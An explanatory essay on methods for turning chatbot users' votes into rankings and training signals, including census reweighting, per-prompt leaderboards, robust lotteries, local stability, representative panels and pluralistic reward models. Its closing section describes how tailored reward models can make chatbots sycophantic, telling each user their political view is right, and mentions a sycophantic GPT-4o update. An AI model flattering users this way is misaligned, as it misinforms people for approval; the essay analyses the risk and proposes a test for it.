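Current users know what they want from a chatbot and bring real tasks to it, so a ranking based on their votes should predict fairly well what similar people will like next month. But it leaves out everyone who has never tried a chatbot or has given up on them, perhaps because the models worked badly for them. If developers tune their models to the ranking, those people have even less reason to use one.

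The case for asking the general public is strongest for chatbots that a large part of society uses for news and advice, because those chatbots can affect people who never vote on a leaderboard. A census also gives the platform a fixed target that outsiders can check. But many raters would judge tasks they never do, and someone still has to choose which country's public to ask. Matching the census also doesn't guarantee that the raters' opinions match the public's. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) warn in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

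AI answers often affect people who didn't ask for them. Job applicants don't see the chatbot that summarises their CVs, and the employer may be happy with summaries that treat some of them unfairly. Asking applicants gives a say to the people harmed by mistakes. However, no census lists them, the group changes with every use, and someone who didn't get the job may object to an accurate summary.

Experts can catch errors that other raters miss, which matters most where errors are dangerous. But they are expensive, disagree with each other, and may misjudge what a lay person will understand. Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert.

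Different groups can make different decisions. The hospital could let surgeons reject any model that gives wrong instructions, then let patients choose among the rest. That seems better than averaging the two groups' votes, which could let a clear letter with the wrong dose win. But the hospital would still have to decide which group has the final say on each question.

Once someone has chosen whom a ranking should serve, several methods can combine the votes:

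| Method | What it needs besides votes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Each rater's group, and each group's share of the population | One ranking |
| Separate rankings | Each rater's group, or the text of each prompt | One ranking per group or prompt |
| Portfolio | Candidate rankings from many groups | A few rankings or models |
| Maximal lottery | Nothing | A probability for each model |
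| Robust lottery | Each rater's group | A probability for each model |
| Local stability | Many comparisons from each rater | One ranking |

### Reweighting to a census

Post-stratification calculates each group's result separately, then averages the results, weighting each by the group's share of the population. In the earlier example, group X chose model A 55% of the time and cast 80% of the votes, while group Y chose it 40% of the time. If each group is half of the population, reweighting lowers A's win rate from 52% to 47.5%, so A loses its lead.

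Each vote from X now counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 of a vote, and each vote from Y counts as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 votes.

Weighting some votes heavily makes the result less precise. With 1,000 votes in this example, the reweighted result is about as precise as one from 640 unweighted votes. If Y had cast only 20 of the 1,000 votes, the reweighted result would be about as precise as one from 78 unweighted votes, because half of it would depend on those 20 votes.

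Reweighting also can't account for a group that nobody sampled. Suppose a third group, Z, makes up 20% of the population but cast no votes, while X and Y make up 40% each. X and Y together contribute 38 percentage points to A's win rate. Z could add between 0 and 20 points, so A's true win rate could be anywhere from 38% to 58%. A would win only if Z chose it more than 60% of the time, and the votes from X and Y can't show whether Z would.

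A similar problem arises when the sampled members of a group differ from the rest of the group. For example, giving more weight to the over-55s on an online research panel doesn't make them more like over-55s who avoid computers.

Petrova and colleagues use post-stratification for HUMAINE's overall ranking. They start with a model's general score and add the census-weighted average of its adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics:

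population score = skill + 0.58 × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

This step makes little difference if the sample is already balanced. Suppose a model's age adjustments are +0.12 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle group and −0.12 for the oldest. The youngest and oldest groups then rate the model about 48 Elo points apart. If the three groups make up 30%, 32% and 38% of adults, their average adjustment is −0.0096, which lowers the model's overall score by only about 2 points. The result describes the average member of the public more accurately, but the overall ranking doesn't show how much young and old disagree.

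The method also requires a suitable census. Petrova and colleagues limited HUMAINE to the US and UK partly because they needed census data for the weights. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which applies the same technique to web pages, points out that the target population determines which question the result answers. An Arena ranking weighted to US adults could have a different winner from one weighted to the world's internet users, and both could be correct.

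### Separate rankings

A platform can publish a separate ranking for each group instead of averaging votes across groups. A Polish student could then see a ranking based only on the votes of Polish students, unaffected by larger groups.

Scoring each group of voters separately makes the scores less precise. In Arena's late November text ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon has 4,255 votes and a margin of error of about 10 Elo points. If Arena divided those votes equally among 16 groups, each group's score for the model would have a margin of about 40 points, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place.

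Rankings for particular tasks run into the same limit. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL requests make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get enough on SQL.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts a ranking for a prompt without needing votes on that prompt. The researchers replaced the output layer of a small language model so that it takes a prompt and produces a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models, and they trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. A new SQL question can therefore get its own ranking, based on votes on prompts that the software treats as similar.

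The system predicted unseen votes much better than the ordinary pooled ranking did. Frick and colleagues also tested it as a router, which sends each prompt to the model it expects to do best. Arena's voters compared answers from four versions of the router with answers from ordinary models for about a week in January 2025. All four scored higher than the best single model available to them, Gemini-exp-1206. The top version led that model by 25 points, which means it would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. The researchers attribute part of its result to chance because a larger version scored lower.

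The router helped more with the kinds of prompts that a single model handled badly. In its weakest category, the best router scored 51 points higher than the best single model did in its own weakest category.

This is good evidence that differences between prompts matter, but the system can't account for people who want different answers to the same prompt. It receives no information about the voter, so two lawyers who send the same question get the same ranking. Frick and colleagues suggest combining the predictions for someone's past prompts into a personal ranking. In their tests, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking for a whole category, such as maths. A personal ranking would reflect what the person asks about, but not how their judgments differ from the average voter's.

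### Portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose a compromise between one ranking and hundreds. They look for a small set of rankings, called a portfolio, so that almost every vote fits at least one of them.

A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winning model at least a set minimum chance of winning. That minimum appears to be 65%. Five rankings together cover 96% of the votes in the Arena data, while the single pooled ranking covers 21%.

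Moondra and colleagues start with 389 candidate rankings, one for all votes and the rest for groups such as Thai prompts or Arabic coding prompts. Their software picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. They conclude that most users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

The 96% figure doesn't support this, because five random rankings would cover about as many votes. Suppose the models are ranked in random order, with scores far enough apart that the higher-ranked model in any pair has at least a 65% predicted chance of winning. That ranking covers about half of all votes. Five such rankings, drawn independently, miss a vote only if all five put the loser ahead, which happens one time in 32, so together they cover about 97%.

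Even one random ranking of this kind would cover more votes than the pooled ranking. The pooled ranking covers only 21% of votes because the models are close and it rarely gives any of them a 65% chance of winning. Coverage does not penalise confident errors, so it favours rankings that exaggerate the gaps between models, as rankings from small groups tend to do. The five selected rankings come from Thai prompts, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese maths prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian prompts that require specialist knowledge. These seem unlikely to represent the main types of Arena voter.

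The portfolio is also scored using whichever of its five rankings fits best, chosen after the winner is known. A new user would need to know beforehand which of the five to follow. A fairer test would choose the five rankings from one set of votes, assign each new voter to one of them using only the voter's language and prompt, and measure how well that ranking predicted the vote.

Moondra and colleagues also build portfolios of models, which could be more useful because an app could offer its users a short menu. To test these, they count a vote as covered by a model if the model has at least an estimated 80% chance of being as good as the winner. One portfolio of six models covers 39% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six in the pooled ranking. But these figures don't seem directly comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both lists and on its own covers 16% of votes in one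 and 11% in the other.

### Maximal and robust lotteries

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a score. The probabilities are set so that a model drawn at random wins, on average, at least half the time against any single opponent. If one model beats every other model head to head, it gets a probability of 100%. In the earlier example of 100 raters, a maximal lottery would choose A, which beat both rivals 60–40, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula put B first.

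The lottery spreads its probability when no model beats all the others. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups of voters. These are the first model's win rates in each pair:

| Pair | English votes | Spanish votes |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

Model 1 beats both other models in English, so it gets a 100% share. In Spanish, each model beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors, so each gets a third.

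Pooling the two groups makes the lottery very sensitive to the mix of voters:

| English share of votes | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40% | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| 49% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the English share rises from 49% to 51%, model 3's share of the lottery falls from half to zero. Spanish voters, who prefer model 3 to model 1 four times out of five, would then get model 1 every time.

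Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which choose the probabilities that do best under the least favourable mix of voters. The analyst sets how far the mix might move from the one in the data. At zero, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At the other extreme, the mix could be anything, so the lottery has to do as well as possible in whichever group it does worst. For the three models, this is the lowest win rate of several lotteries, in either language and against any opponent:

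| Probabilities for models 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 20% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 30% |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 35% |
| 67%, 33%, 0% | 40% |

The last row shows the fully robust lottery. It includes model 2, even though model 2 loses heavily to model 1 in both languages. Adding model 2 helps the lottery against model 3 among Spanish voters, and is less bad for English voters than adding model 3 would be.

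On Arena data grouped by language, the ordinary maximal lottery assigns all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust version spreads its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes the researchers had held back, the robust version improved win rates in the worst-served languages and modestly lowered them in the best-served ones.

The robust version also seems less prone to fitting noise. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the votes used to choose it than on the held-back votes, compared with about 2 points for the fully robust version. Noise can still affect which models the robust version includes, because the worst-served group has the most influence and may also be the smallest. The Chinese group had only about ten votes per pair of models, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage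 points.

Both kinds of lottery resist crowding by copies of a model. Khalaf and colleagues proved that adding copies no better than the original doesn't change the other models' probabilities in a robust lottery, so a developer gains nothing by filling the board with near-duplicates. But extra copies can change the order under the Bradley-Terry formula, because they change which opponents the other models face.

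The main drawback of a lottery is that it doesn't rank the models. An app could use the probabilities to divide its traffic among several models, but few people would want a randomly chosen chatbot each time they asked a question. A buyer could instead shortlist every model with a positive probability. The calculation can also include a budget, so that the shortlist has room for cheaper models.

### Local stability

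Haghtalab and colleagues still produce a ranking, but they want its top few models to include one that suits each large group of people. They assume that people will try those models and settle on the one they like best.

Their standard is called local stability. A shortlist of k models passes unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. For a shortlist of three, the limit is one third. A ranking is stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass.

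The two imaginary populations described earlier show what this adds. Both produce the same Bradley-Terry ranking, with a, b and c at the top. A shortlist of those three passes for the second population, where it includes everyone's favourite.

In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse, so 40% prefer f to all of the top three. This exceeds the limit of one third, so the shortlist fails. Moving f to second place would fix it, because everyone's favourite would then be in the top two.

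With the fix, second place would no longer mean second best for a typical user, because f loses 60–40 to every other model in the first population. That is fine for people who try several models, but it would mislead a company that picks the runner-up because the winner is too expensive.

Neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor a maximal lottery can distinguish the two populations, because they produce the same pairwise results. The platform needs several comparisons from the same person to find out that people who prefer f to a also prefer f to b and c.

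Haghtalab and colleagues designed software that collects those comparisons. It selects some models, surveys a sample of users to find out who is satisfied with them, and then adds models for those who aren't. It repeats this until the shortlist is full.

If the shortlist has k models, the share of people who prefer an outside model to the whole shortlist is provably at most about 16/k. This guarantee is weak because 16/k is below 100% only when the shortlist has more than 16 models. For the top k places of a full ranking, the limit rises to about 64/k, so it guarantees nothing about the top 64 places.

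The number of comparisons each person must make is a bigger obstacle. It grows in proportion to k/ε², where ε is the error the analyst allows in estimating who is satisfied. With a shortlist of k = 10 and an error of 0.05, k/ε² is 4,000, and the limit is about 39/k instead of 16/k. Reducing the error to 0.01 lowers the limit to about 19/k but raises k/ε² to 100,000. The actual number of comparisons also depends on a constant and a logarithm, but these figures are far above the 2.8 votes per internet address in Arena's early data.

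In simulations, the method did much better than its guarantee. To create realistic users, Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a ranking of Arena's 20 top-ranked models to each of its 20 largest prompt categories, then generated imaginary people whose tastes clustered around those rankings. When people stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry shortlist failed for the top four and top five. With a moderate spread, it failed only for the top five, and with a wide spread it always passed, because no large group agreed on an alternative. The new rankings passed in every case, including those from a simpler version of the software that adds one model at a time but has no strong guarantee.

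The simulation shows that Arena's ranking could leave out a large group if each person stuck to one kind of task. Real users ask for help with different kinds of tasks, such as code and recipes, which would make their overall preferences more alike. The simulation also assumes that people never contradict themselves, but raters often choose differently when they judge the same comparison again.

Arena couldn't apply the method to its existing votes, because each comparison a person sees has to depend on their previous answers. A platform could try it with a few hundred paid raters, who would be more willing than casual visitors to make many comparisons.

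### Training on a representative panel

Developers can also change how votes affect a chatbot's training. Sana and colleagues borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery within demographic quotas. They drew a panel of 145 people from 1,394 PRISM raters so that it roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained a small Llama model on the panel's choices alone. They trained a second version on everyone's choices, but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn for the panel.

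GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 rules. A broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on the rules. The panel-trained model won 61.8% of its comparisons with a model trained on all the votes without weights, and the weighted version won only 52.0%.

Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative sample produces a model closer to the public's values. But they also prove that weighting everyone by their chance of being selected for a panel gives, on average, the same training objective as drawing the panel. If representativeness were the main reason for the improvement, the two methods should have done about equally well.

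Much of the panel version's lead probably comes from something other than its demographic balance. Every model trained for the same number of steps, which meant two passes through the full data but about 20 through the panel's much smaller set. The panel version still came first when the researchers retrained it for fewer steps, so repetition may not be the whole explanation. They may also have drawn a lucky panel. Comparing it with several panels of 145 people drawn without quotas would help separate these effects. Until then, 52.0% is probably a better guide to what demographic balance achieves.

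The panel also drew only 56 of its 145 members from PRISM's US study, so a British rater could fill a quota place meant for an American of the same age and education.

### Reward models that keep disagreement

An ordinary reward model can give the same score to an answer that everyone finds acceptable and one that half the raters love and the other half dislike. A reward model that predicts a range of scores can distinguish the two. A developer could then favour the first answer for a general audience, or offer the second only to people likely to want it.

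One common design describes each answer by an average score and a variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ converts the result into a probability. The probability is 60% if A's average is 1 point higher and the square root is 4, but also if the gap is 2 points and the square root is 8. Votes alone therefore can't show how large the disagreement is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels for the quality of individual answers, which fix the scale. It notes that an earlier model of this type, trained without such labels, performed about as well as the ordinary Bradley-Terry version.

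Another approach is to train several reward models that disagree as often as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a small, weighted set of such models. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the models that score A higher should have about 70% of the total weight. Each model represents a consistent point of view and can be used to train its own chatbot. The method needs no information about who the raters are, so it suits anonymous votes.

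That is also its weakness, because without repeated votes from the same people, the software could treat ordinary inconsistency as separate points of view. Someone would also have to decide which chatbot each user gets.

**Protecting the worst-off group.** A developer can choose the version of a chatbot that does best in the group that likes it least, instead of the one with the highest average. Suppose group X makes up 80% of users and group Y 20%, and each compares two new versions with the current chatbot:

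| | X prefers it | Y prefers it | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 65% | 35% | 59% | 35% |
| Version 2 | 56% | 54% | 56% | 54% |

Ordinary training favours version 1, which most of Y finds worse than what they had. The worst-off rule favours version 2, and X gives up 9 percentage points for it. Many people would consider that fair, but the rule would make the same choice if Y were 1% of users, or if X had to give up much more to help Y slightly.

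Small samples can also easily distort the rule's results. Suppose eight groups have identical tastes and each casts 100 votes on a new version that is exactly as good as the old one. The lowest of the eight win rates will average about 43% by chance alone. A developer would then change the chatbot to help a group that has no real complaint. Partial pooling would reduce this risk, but it would also make a small group's real complaint harder to see.

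**Adapting to the person.** A reward model can also use a summary of someone's earlier choices or their stated preferences to score answers for that person. This avoids having to define groups, but most people provide too little data. Suppose a typical person chooses the shorter answer 40% of the time and someone else chooses it 60% of the time. It would take about 40 comparisons between answers of different lengths to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, and length is only one of many traits. Consistent with this, tailoring to the individual added only a little to training on everyone's ratings in the two-year follow-up to PRISM.

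### Tailoring and flattery

Better tailoring could make chatbots more sycophantic. Suppose half of users support a new tax and half oppose it, and everyone prefers answers that take their side. Training a reward model on all the votes would not push it toward either side, because the two halves cancel out. A personal reward model would learn each user's position. The chatbot would then tell supporters that the tax is wise and opponents that it is foolish, and every user might rate it higher than before.

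Pooling votes only partly protects against sycophancy. People often reveal their opinions in the prompt, so a chatbot trained on everyone's votes can still learn to agree with whoever is asking. HUMAINE's raters rewarded sycophancy on average, and so did the training of the GPT-4o update that became sycophantic, which included a signal from ordinary user ratings. A chatbot that remembers a user's opinions could flatter that user even when the prompt doesn't reveal them. Letting users choose among chatbots with different points of view carries a similar risk, since many would presumably choose the one that agrees with them.

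Some tailoring is still reasonable. A person who wants short answers in plain English is no worse informed for getting them. A developer could let personal preferences affect length, tone and format, and judge accuracy with a shared reward model that experts have checked. The boundary between style and accuracy is not always clear, because a shorter answer may leave out the caveat the user would least like to read.

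Developers could test for the problem by creating two user histories with opposite political views, asking the tailored chatbot the same factual questions from each, and having raters who have seen neither history check whether the facts in the answers differ.
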